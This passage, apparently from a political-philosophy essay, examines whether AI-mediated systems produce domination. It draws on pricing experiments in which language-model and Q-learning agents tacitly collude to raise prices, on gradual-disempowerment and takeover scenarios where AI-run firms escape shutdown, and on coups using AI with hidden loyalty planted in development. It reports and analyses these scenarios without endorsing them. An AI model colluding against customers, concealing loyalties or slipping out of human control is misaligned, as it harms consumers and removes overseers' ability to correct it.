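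Deterrence also has the weakness that Gädeke found in pepper spray. It discourages interference without giving the weaker party any recognised say, and it works only for those who can afford it. The European Union might be able to fund it by pooling money, but Portugal alone could not, and neither could most of the countries in the middle tier of 2025. For them, a mixture of open models, several suppliers and some shared computing is more realistic than independence. This could prevent any single company or government from cutting them off, but leave them just as dependent on the suppliers as a group.

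## Pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement

Suppliers can disadvantage their customers as a group without consulting one another, and their software may be able to do so without their knowledge. Economists have tested this by letting pricing programs compete in simulated markets where the programs cannot communicate. The results show how separate decision-makers can produce a joint effect that nobody planned, in more detail than any record of investors or governments could.

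### Two programs and a table of prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. In every round, each seller's program chose one of fifteen prices and then observed its profit and the other seller's price. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In the researchers' main experiment, a program updated one cell after each round:

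new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest estimate. Nobody gave them information about how the market worked or instructions to cooperate.

The researchers measured profit on a linear scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the competitive profit, which sellers earn when each charges the price that earns it the most in a single round, given the other's price. A score of 1 means the profit a monopolist would earn by owning both firms. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs' average score was between 0.7 and 0.9.

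To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other program lowered its price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that made the first cut lost more than it gained. Human cartels discipline their members in much the same way. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

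According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), economists dispute whether such results show real coordination, because similar prices can arise when programs experiment too little. The punishments and the memory test suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A more serious problem is that the programs learn slowly. In one setting, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. Their learning was also specific to their partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, the score fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, although it recovered fairly quickly.

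### Language models and petrol stations

Language models can set prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds and asked each, in ordinary language, to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, but prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Prices rose further when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

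The models also wrote plans for the next round, and some included warnings against price wars. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers reset the market to an earlier round and replaced a model's plan with such a warning. The model then charged more, by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. This small effect shows that the plans influenced the prices.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. That is a score of 0.43 on the scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), well below what the Q-learning programs achieved but still far from competitive. A merchant who asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would collude with other sellers could expect the answer to be no. Several merchants might therefore use such models in good faith and still overcharge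 their customers together.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Two of the same researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the rise in those markets at almost 40 per cent. After adoption, stations were also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, much as the programs in the simulation did.

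Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers had to infer it from sudden shifts in pricing, such as more frequent changes or faster responses to rivals. They also couldn't see which product a station had bought, so two programs may have learned separately to keep prices high, or both stations may have used the same supplier, which is closer to an ordinary cartel with a go-between. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand acted anticompetitively.

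### When prices stay competitive

More recent studies have found the effect easy to disrupt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. When two copies were instructed to plan for the long run, prices settled about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one copy prioritised immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Three sellers charged even more than two, but five charged only 3 per cent above the competitive level.

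The number of sellers isn't decisive, however. Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies at their lowest reasoning settings. Four copies of Claude scored 0.79 on the profit scale and four of Gemini scored 0.72, but four of DeepSeek scored only 0.24. Four copies of GPT made no extra profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models did not lower profits in general, but markets with two or more GPT sellers never settled.

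Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, one in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs ended up near the competitive price. This doesn't refute the 2020 simulations, because Q-learning wasn't among the seven programs in the main comparison. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. When they saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing less often, competition pushed prices down. A seller could thus change the outcome for everyone through a technical choice with no obvious connection to cartels.

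Prices are also unusually well suited to this kind of coordination. Sellers choose a single number, face the same rivals hundreds of times, can respond to a price cut in the next round, and all gain if prices stay high. A government's decisions about sanctions or asylum rarely have these features, so we can't infer from the experiments how often programs advising different governments would produce a similar joint effect.

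### Who has power over the driver

Suppose a town has two petrol stations whose programs have learned to keep prices high. Each owner controls only one price, and a driver can escape it by crossing the road unless the other station is expensive too. The owners have no joint plan, so they are not a group agent. These facts complicate the view, which seems natural, that the programs are tools and any power over local drivers belongs to the owners, who chose the software, profit from it and can switch it off.

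The station owners are somewhat closer to being a latent team than investors who leave a country separately, because each station's software responds when the other cuts its price. But that response only deters the other station from offering drivers a better deal, whereas the white customers in the segregated café were ready to help one another. The café customers also knew they could rely on one another, while the station owners may have no idea what their programs have learned. If the owners find out and carry on because each expects the other to do the same, it becomes much harder to deny that they are acting as a team.

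Lee's results make it difficult to single out one seller as the dominator. In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and led the others to raise theirs, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers.

Another possibility is that the programs themselves are agents. List and Pettit require only that an agent represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and act on its surroundings to achieve them. One of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A Q-learning program seems to meet these conditions, since its table represents what each price is likely to earn and it acts to increase profit. Language models meet them more clearly, because they also write plans that consider how a rival will respond, and those plans affect the prices they set.

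The test may even be too easy to pass. If something disturbs the prices, the two Q-learning programs bring them back up together, and in 92 per cent of sessions they did this from every possible starting point. From the outside, the pair looks rather like the robot with its cylinders. But the pair has no representation of the market beyond the two tables, and no procedure for forming one. Two thermostats can also keep a room at a steady temperature together, and nobody thinks they form a third agent.

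Being an agent isn't enough to make a program a dominator either. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot be dominating agents because they have no wills or intentions. On List and Pettit's account, a program can have goals and act on them, so this argument doesn't settle the matter. A better reason to deny that the pricing programs dominate is that they have little discretion over what to demand. A slave owner is dangerous partly because he could come to want almost anything from his slave, whereas a Q-learning program can only choose from a list of prices. A language model could pursue many other aims, but the seller writes its instructions. A program whose owner could neither choose its aims nor stop it would be a much better candidate for a dominator, but none of these experiments involves one.

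That leaves the possibility that the programs are part of a structure. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, which helps drivers compare them but also lets software detect a rival's price cut at once. The experiments with language models suggest that this kind of visibility matters a good deal. The result resembles structural injustice in Young's sense, but "domination" seems too strong a word for it. Drivers pay too much, and some may struggle as a result, but nobody has gained the power to make them do anything else.

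If both stations instead used one supplier that pooled their data and recommended prices to each, that company could raise prices across the town. American tenants have accused RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, of doing something similar with rents. Clark and Ershov count more than twenty lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. If the tenants are right, identifiable companies could be responsible for at least part of a high rent like Sandy's.

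### The courier and her app

Suppose a delivery company's program rates a courier as too slow and gives her fewer shifts, and she never learns how it measured her speed. The company is still her boss, as with other workers whose tasks an algorithm assigns, so this is agential domination. Whether the program passes List and Pettit's test for agency makes little difference, because even if it is an agent, it works for the company much as a foreman does.

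Automation could still improve her position in some ways. Sparks and Jayaram argue that algorithms leave officials less discretion and remove biases caused by mood, hunger or pride. A courier whose old supervisor kept the best shifts for his friends might welcome that. But the company keeps its own discretion and can now apply a new rule to every courier at once. Sparks and Jayaram accept that automation reduces domination only under the right conditions. In their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, or the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

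A courier could face both problems at once. If several delivery companies let programs set couriers' pay, those programs might learn to keep it low, just as the sellers' programs learned to keep prices high. This is speculation, because the experiments were about selling goods. But if it happened, the courier could leave a company that dominated her and find the same low pay at the others, even though no one had decided on it.

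### Who dominates in the digital world

Hamilton argues that AI already dominates people, mainly through the algorithms behind social media and targeted advertising. He thinks these algorithms can shape what people do and believe, while people have little power over the algorithms. He also describes political domination, in which technology executives and foreign parties can influence a country's elections without answering to its citizens.

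Hamilton's account is less clear about who the dominator is, since he attributes the power sometimes to algorithms and sometimes to the companies that develop them. The companies are the better answer, at least for the systems he discusses, because he also says that the algorithms shape behaviour to benefit their creators. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. The man adapts his behaviour to the software, but Hamilton follows Pettit in requiring interference to be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A company that deliberately hid some news from voters would meet that condition, but an advertisement that happens to reveal a secret doesn't.

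Hamilton's argument is stronger on relations between countries. He criticises Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* for mostly leaving out global governance, even though national rules give multinational companies a great deal of freedom. Citizens of a small country may know which foreign company decides what appears in their news feeds, but their government may have no effective way to make it answer to them.

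## A world order run through many AI systems

A government that can't hold a foreign company to account at least knows which company is responsible. Some AI researchers describe a future in which knowing this would be of little use, because thousands of companies, ministries and armies each hand a few more decisions to AI, for reasons that make sense at the time, and people slowly lose influence over their societies. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling against its owner.

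### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account. It first explains why economies and states serve ordinary people as well as they do. People vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, these institutions can't run without them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people have leverage because they can refuse to cooperate. If AI did the work instead, people would lose that leverage, and their votes and purchases would probably count for less too.

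In the economy, companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and later managers because it decides faster. Most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages, so as wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what those people want and more reason to supply one another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while they control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't get even what they need. Disempowerment could also be less than gradual. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that employ both people and machines employ steadily fewer people as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, one further improvement can make machine production cheaper and put all the human firms out of business at once.

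Culture has also depended on people. Only living people could carry on an ideology, so one that ruined its followers used to run short of them. AI can now write songs and articles and keep people company, so ideas that are bad for people could spread without that check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, adds that people will compete with colleagues who use AI assistants before they have to compete with AI working alone. If these teams of people and AI are more efficient, they may win even when their work fits human values less well than unaided work would.

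States need their citizens for revenue and security. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and polices its streets with machines, has much less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. AI systems might also draft its laws and advise officials on how to interpret them. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which relies on oil income and so has little incentive to look after its people. It recommends taxing AI before governments lose that incentive.

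The comparison needs some care, because the paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. A government can be generous to people whose taxes it doesn't need. But Saudi citizens have very little control over the state that supports them, and republicans would object to that even if the support never stopped.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area make losses in the others worse. Voters might want the state to protect their incomes, but by then the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue, and AI would write much of what voters read about the issue. A state that held back on AI would risk falling behind states that didn't.

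### The walk to the restaurant

Andrew Critch described the mechanism behind such scenarios four years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). An agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

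In his main story, companies buy software to do their managers' work, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies start trading mostly with one another, in a "production web" that needs no human input. Because they supply people with cheap goods, it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, too much depends on them for anyone to shut them down.

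Critch tells the story a second time with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and a third time with banks that automate themselves instead of being left behind, but the ending stays the same. In the third version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules too or accept a smaller place in the world. Northland and Southland had the same problem with tax rates.

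Critch gives two explanations of the ending and considers both correct. One is that many agents each played a part and none was mainly responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, thinks it makes more sense to ask about the whole market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, than about what particular firms may do. Neither Critch nor Gilbert needs to identify a dominator, and Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent.

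Competition doesn't fully explain the outcome, though. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as quickly and pay them the profits. The companies' goals also have to drift away from what their owners want. Critch allows for this by making their true objectives "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody fully understands.

People are also strangely passive in these scenarios. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. He expects organised resistance and serious social conflict, and he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone disrupt a society before the technology arrives. This seems right about politics within a country, but it is less reassuring about relations between states, since a country whose citizens successfully resist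 automation may lose business to one whose citizens don't.

### The argument restated for states

Kulveit and colleagues and Critch are mainly concerned with humanity as a whole. A similar argument about states would go like this:

1. Decisions that limit what a state can do pass through AI systems.
2. Those systems react alike to what the state does.
3. Leaving the arrangement would cost the state too much.
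4. Nobody controls the total effect.
5. So the state's people suffer domination.

The first premise is already partly true. Ministries run services on foreign AI models, and a supplier or its government can cut off their access. It is less clear that AI sets the terms on which governments borrow. Computers have traded government bonds for years, but there is little public evidence that lenders let AI judge a country's laws without a person checking the result.

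We have some reason to expect AI systems to react alike. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when many AI agents share the same weaknesses, an unusual case can make them all fail at once. They then reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks like agreement. But in the pricing experiments, models from different companies could behave quite differently in the same market. Systems may also agree because they are right. If a law really makes a country less likely to repay its debts, for example, every competent lender should notice.

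Some arrangements are harder to leave than others. A ministry can replace an AI model within months, though the new one may be worse, whereas a state with large debts can't easily stop borrowing. Critch's story about countries that relax their rules makes the third premise plausible for regulation in general, but it doesn't provide evidence for it.

The fourth premise fits bond markets well, because they have many lenders and no common leader, but it fits the supply of AI badly, because a few companies and the American government control so much of it. This is a problem for the whole argument, because the best reason to expect lenders' systems to react alike is that they might all use the same underlying model, and the company that makes that model may well control the total effect. If every lender uses a different model, nobody controls the effect, but it is less certain that the systems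 will react alike. The premises that the systems react alike and that nobody controls the effect therefore support each other less than they seem to, though both can still be true, for instance if separate developers train their models on much the same data.

### A new law and a two-point rise

Suppose a country called Eastland has debt equal to its GDP. All the debt is in five-year bonds, so Eastland has to refinance a fifth each year, and it pays 3 per cent interest. Its parliament passes a law that lets workers elect a third of the board of every large company. Several hundred lenders use AI systems to read new laws and estimate the risk of lending. These systems separately raise their risk estimates for Eastland, and the interest rate on its new bonds rises to 5 per cent.

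In the first year, Eastland pays the extra two points on a fifth of its debt, which comes to 0.4 per cent of GDP. The cost grows as more of the old bonds fall due. The table assumes that GDP stays the same, that Eastland pays the extra interest out of its budget, and that a repeal would immediately return the rate to 3 per cent.

| Year | Debt at 5% if the law stays | Extra cost if the law stays | Extra cost if parliament repeals it after a year |
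|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Total | | 6.0% | 2.0% |

After the fifth year, the law would go on costing Eastland 2 per cent of GDP a year, as much as NATO long asked its members to spend on defence. Repeal would end the extra cost. Eastland could avoid the lenders only by repaying its bonds as they fell due, which would take 20 per cent of GDP each year. Its parliament would probably repeal the law.

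Even if the law itself is harmless, a system that expects other lenders to charge Eastland more has reason to mark Eastland down, because higher interest makes its debt harder to repay. Jedlička gives a classic example of such a self-fulfilling belief, in which a sound bank fails because its customers think it will and withdraw their money.

Human lenders could do all this too, as Mitterrand's advisers knew when they worried about speculators. AI mainly affects whether Eastland can argue back. Its finance minister could remind a fund manager that German companies have had workers on their boards for decades, but if the manager always follows the system, there is no point in talking to her. To please its lenders, the ministry might start drafting its laws in whatever terms the systems seem to rate highly, without knowing why they do, even though no person would be judging the laws.

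### Four verdicts on Eastland

Pettit and Lovett would say that nobody dominates Eastland, because no single lender can move the interest rate. Like the investors in Jaarte's Capital Flight, the lenders are neither a group agent nor a latent team, and each AI system works for its own lender. Eastland may still have a strong case for new international rules on lending, but its complaint would be that those rules are missing, not that someone dominates it. Pettit and Lovett's answer would change if one fund held enough of the debt to set the rate by itself.

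Gädeke's verdict depends on details that the example leaves open. Systemic domination, in her sense, requires unequal standing as well as constraint. If the systems would mark down any country that passed such a law, Eastland is under pressure, but the law hasn't lowered its standing relative to other countries. If they mark down Eastland but not Germany for the same law, perhaps because they learned from decades of human judgements about which countries are respectable, Eastland has a good case that it is dominated. It could also draw on Gädeke's argument that, in a state of nature, the lack of effective institutions itself empowers the forceful and so produces domination. International finance is far from a state of nature, but it has no bankruptcy court for states, and this regularly favours lenders over borrowers.

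AI creates a difficulty for Gädeke's account, which treats status as a practice between humans and explicitly sets aside beings, such as deities and aliens, that might not need anyone's support to dominate. In Eastland's case, the domination would have to come from the fund managers, pension trustees and officials who accept the systems' estimates and act on them. Her account applies as long as there are many such people, but it can explain less as their number falls, even if Eastland's position gets no better.

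Jaarte would say that the lenders dominate many of Eastland's citizens. He mentions in a footnote that holders of public debt may influence policy by refusing to buy bonds or by demanding high interest. The lenders in the example would all respond to the law in the same way, making it irrational to keep. Eastlanders can't force enough of the lenders to consider their interests. The lenders therefore dominate people who need public services that the government would cut to pay the interest, but may not dominate those with secure incomes.

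Jaarte's definition doesn't fit AI perfectly. It defines a shared propensity partly by people's beliefs, and a lender who leaves everything to an AI system may have no beliefs about Eastland's law. Jaarte allows fairly general descriptions of the propensity, so one could instead describe it as a readiness to charge more whenever the system reports a higher risk. A harder problem is that the behaviour must fall under a publicly recognised category. If the systems respond to a pattern in Eastland's laws that nobody has noticed or named, it is doubtful that the lenders are an identifiable collective. The definition might then stop applying in the cases where Eastlanders least understand what is happening to them.

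Young would call this a structural injustice, since many people bring it about while following accepted rules. It also fits her broad definition of domination, because the combined decisions of lenders abroad determine the conditions in which Eastlanders act, and Eastlanders have no comparable influence over those lenders. Responsibility would be shared very widely, including by a nurse in another country whose pension fund holds Eastland's bonds and by Eastlanders whose own pension funds lend to other states in the same way.

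Pettit and Lovett seem right that Eastland has no master, since the lenders can make one law expensive but can't tell Eastland to pass another. Jaarte is more convincing about why the lenders' influence still matters to the people who voted for the law. The term "quasi-domination" fits these lenders, as it fits investors who each decide separately to leave a country. AI doesn't turn this into full domination, but it may remove one of Eastland's few protections, which was that some of the lenders were people who might listen.

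### Who stands behind the systems

Each system in the example belongs to a lender and uses a model that somebody developed. No lender dominates Eastland individually, because none can move its interest rate alone. But a company that develops models could dominate Eastland. If lenders with four-fifths of the money used its model, the company could change Eastland's interest rate by retraining it. Pettit thinks that a dominator must be aware of its power, and the company might not be at first. But a letter of complaint from Eastland's finance minister would be enough to inform the company, which would then dominate Eastland.

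This objection is therefore a good one wherever lenders depend on a single supplier, and such cases belong with those of states that rely on foreign AI companies. When the systems are separate, finding an owner for each one doesn't help. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses giving AI agents a legal form, the A-corp, with human owners. That would make it easier to establish who is liable when one agent causes harm. But if several hundred lenders each lawfully raised their price, a court still couldn't hold any of them liable.

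Owners may also have less control than they appear to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a condition in which people keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence. A lender that often overruled its AI system might lose money to rivals that didn't, and might eventually stop overruling it. This pressure doesn't excuse the lender, since a slave owner who would go bankrupt if he freed his slaves still dominates them. But it does mean that persuading one lender to be more considerate would do little for Eastland.

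### If every state is equally exposed

AI systems could treat every state alike and there could still be domination. Jaarte does say that dependence is harmless when it is mutual, but that would require Eastland to have as much power over its lenders as they have over it, and equality among borrowers doesn't ensure this. An owner dominates all ten of his slaves even if they are equally exposed to him. Pressure on the lenders doesn't make the dependence mutual either. Jaarte observes that competition limits capitalists' freedom but that the pressure comes mostly from other capitalists, so it doesn't give anyone else power over them.

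Some republicans would reject the objection for another reason. Jaarte notes that Lovett and Andreas Schmidt think domination can be mutual. On their view, two states that could each ruin the other would dominate each other. Jaarte disagrees because the two states could still pass the eyeball test.

Some states are more exposed than others. If a country's debt were half its GDP and it refinanced only a tenth of that debt each year, the same two-point rise would cost it 0.1 per cent of GDP in the first year and 1 per cent after ten years. A state that borrows in its own currency can also get help from its central bank, which Greece could not do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns more generally that AI may widen the power gap between the Global North and the Global South.

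The objection is much stronger against the final form of the scenario. If all humans lost their influence, including the lenders and the heads of AI companies, no group of people would be the more powerful party, so neither Gädeke nor Jaarte could easily say that some people dominate others. The AI systems might be dominators by that stage, because nobody could choose their aims or stop them. Pettit's theory would allow this if one system, or an organised group of them, had power over people and could use it at will. If the systems were as disunited as the lenders in the example, calling them dominators would require extending Jaarte's account to collectives of machines, which he doesn't discuss.

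### Misfortune or injustice

Finally, one could object that losing control is just bad luck. Nobody intended Eastland's higher interest rate, and republicans don't think the weather can dominate people. Jaarte answers part of this objection well. Perhaps nobody in his trampling crowd is to blame, but the harm still results from what people did, and a just society would try to prevent it. Lenders could likewise test how their systems respond to new laws, and governments could require lenders to give reasons. If they could do this at a reasonable cost and don't, Eastland's position is more than bad luck.

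The reply shows that there is an injustice, but not that it is domination. Many unjust harms, such as deaths on badly designed roads, don't involve anyone's power over anyone else. Eastland's case resembles domination because its government has to consider how the lenders' systems will react before it passes each law, whereas drivers on a dangerous road don't have to please anyone.

If people lost their influence permanently, it would be harder to say what kind of complaint they had. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Once nobody could change the system, there might be no one to whom they could usefully complain, and their position would resemble living in a bad climate. They could still blame the earlier generation that let this happen while it had a choice.

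### Power in a few hands

All of this assumes that power will remain spread out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could help one leader or a small group seize it. Anyone who wanted to take over a country used to need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could do their work and remain loyal to one leader. Someone might even hide that loyalty in the system during development. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI would have a further advantage over everyone who might resist.

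Davidson compares the two dangers in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. But if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He also can't see how the few dozen people who lead the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose their power if their AI did what they wanted, since it could warn them of the danger and help them cooperate. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. These are rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, so his estimate deserves little weight.

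*Also very rough response*, by a co-author of the paper, argues that AI in a large institution will serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. It compares this to the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although he has almost no say in it. Another commenter points out that kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought his parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his fate. The correction is fair and suggests that presidents and company heads would notice if they were losing control and would fight to keep it.

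A second author gives a better reason to think they might fail. Leaders who want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct. Some may also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and then leave everything to their AI. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest to do the same.

Davidson eventually constructs a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of states, and customers who increasingly prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them the truth. Power could hardly stay so dispersed if chips and models remained as concentrated as they were in June 2026, when the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

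The two forecasts could also describe successive stages of one process. Davidson accepts that everyone else might lose power because elites left markets and competition alone, even if the elites never tried to seize it. Eastland would then go from having hundreds of lenders who couldn't give it orders to having a few owners who could. Pettit's theory would count only the later stage as domination, when Eastland would have much less chance of resisting it.

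## How to contest power that no one holds

Eastland's finance minister could ask each of the country's several hundred lenders to bring its interest rate back down, and each could truthfully reply that it sets only the rate on its own loans. This is a problem for republicans, who rely heavily on contestation, meaning a challenge that can force power to be justified or changed. Contestation normally needs an addressee who can listen to a complaint, give reasons and then act differently. Agential domination always provides one, because anyone who can choose to interfere can also explain that choice and reverse it. When the euro-area ministers refused to give Greece more time in June 2015, for example, Varoufakis knew whom to address.

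### Decisions, positions and rules

The courier whom a program rates as too slow can contest that decision by asking her company to check the rating. She can also contest the company's position, for instance by forming a union strong enough to stop it from cutting anyone's shifts without a reason. Or she can contest the rules by campaigning for a law on how delivery companies may use such programs.

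Eastland can contest many decisions, but winning one would achieve very little. If a lender's system has confused workers' seats on company boards with nationalisation, the ministry can point out the mistake. The lender might correct its estimate, but it would have little reason to accept 3 per cent while other lenders were getting 5. No lender is in a position to set the rate, so there is nobody whose power Eastland could usefully limit. Building its own AI models wouldn't help either, because foreign lenders would go on using theirs.

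Eastland's remaining option is to seek changes to the rules. It could ask for a requirement that lenders explain why their systems count a law against a state, or for a court that can reduce the debts of a state in trouble. Kolodny, in *Replies*, suggests something similar for social inequality. When "material and symbolic frameworks" give some people greater power, authority or unmerited regard than others, he thinks the natural remedy is to change the frameworks.

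But somebody has to change them. Sandy can ask her city to build cheaper flats even if nobody on the council caused the shortage, and the courier can write to her member of parliament. Eastland has no world parliament to write to, so it would have to persuade other governments, and the lenders and savers they represent, to create a body it can appeal to. They may well ask why they owe Eastland anything, since they haven't broken any rules.

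### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) tries to explain how people can owe something to the victims of an injustice that nobody can trace to them. She contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model, which courts use, assigns responsibility for a harm to a particular agent who acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing, and this tends to clear everyone else.

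Young wants to keep this model for factory managers who break labour law or hire thugs to beat workers, but she thinks it isn't enough for long supply chains. For example, an importer, an exporter, a contractor and a small factory stood between the American retailer J.C. Penney and Philippine workers who made its clothes at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

Young's alternative, the social connection model, makes everyone who contributes to an unjust process responsible for helping to change it. Young uses it to question conditions that count as normal under the liability model, such as high unemployment around the factories. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, because the process is still going on. If one factory shuts down, Young warns, two more are likely to open somewhere else. People share the responsibility and can meet it only by acting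 together, since one shopper's boycott won't change working conditions. Victims share it too. Garment workers have the strongest interest in better conditions and know useful things about how the factories run, and monitoring schemes that leave them out often fail.

She also thinks that blame works badly in politics. People who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can always find someone. If Eastland accused a fund manager of overruling its voters, the manager could name several hundred others who did the same.

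Some people still have to do more than others. In a longer version of the essay, Young (2006) gives four grounds for deciding who: power over the process, privilege within it, an interest in changing it, and the ability to act collectively. In Eastland's case, the largest lenders have the most power, along with any developer whose model many of them use. Savers in the lending countries are privileged, because they earn more when Eastland pays more and could manage with slightly less. Eastlanders have the strongest interest in change. Trade unions and pension funds are already organised to act collectively. Eastland can use these grounds to decide whom to approach first, but it still has to work out how to persuade them, because a large lender may have the power to change things and a strong interest in leaving them alone.

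### The danger of taking charge

In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) argues that Young's model pays too little attention to power among the people who are supposed to put things right. She makes the same criticism of models that assign responsibility by the outcomes people cause or by their capacity to help. People who fight domination without considering the power among them may reproduce it. For example, if capacity alone decided who was responsible, the American government should presumably take charge of regulating AI companies, because it is better able to do so than any other government. Germany and Poland would then depend even more on Washington.

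Gädeke distinguishes political from moral responsibility. Dominators, peripheral agents and the dominated all have political responsibility, because each occupies a position in the structure and helps to reproduce it. They have to acknowledge that position and undermine it, not simply use it. Moral responsibility concerns how people act in a context of domination. A man in the sexist society who treats every woman decently may be morally blameless, but he still benefits from its norms and has a political responsibility to oppose them. Bystanders who play no part in reproducing the domination have only a limited responsibility to support those who fight it.

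This distinction explains why finding culprits isn't enough. In her paper on the mugger, Gädeke had already warned that if we treat domination as misbehaviour by a few people, we will think that punishing them solves the problem. But her account places a heavy burden on the people at the bottom. Consider an official in Eastland who drafts laws in whatever terms seem to get better results from the lenders' systems. She does nothing immoral and may save money for hospitals. But if the systems rank Eastland below other countries, she is using its weak position and so confirming it. Gädeke's account seems to require her to work against that position, perhaps by publishing what the ministry changed and why. That is reasonable if the consequences are small, but if it leads to another interest rate rise, poorer Eastlanders will pay for it.

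### If everyone is responsible

A common objection to this kind of theory is that a duty everyone shares doesn't bind anyone in particular. The fund manager can sincerely agree that she shares responsibility for what happens to Eastland and then do nothing, because nobody can say what her share is. Young admits that her model leaves such questions open, and adds that most people take part in too many unjust processes to work on all of them.

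One reply is to divide the duty by social role. *What is My Role in Changing the System?* argues that people are responsible for structural injustice as parents, colleagues, employers or citizens, because social structures both shape and depend on what people do in these roles. This makes the duty much more definite. The fund manager could ask her firm to test how its system reacts to harmless new laws, and a pension trustee could ask to see the results. But a role can also be an excuse. The fund manager's job is to earn a return for savers, and she could say that being lenient with Eastland would mean doing that job badly.

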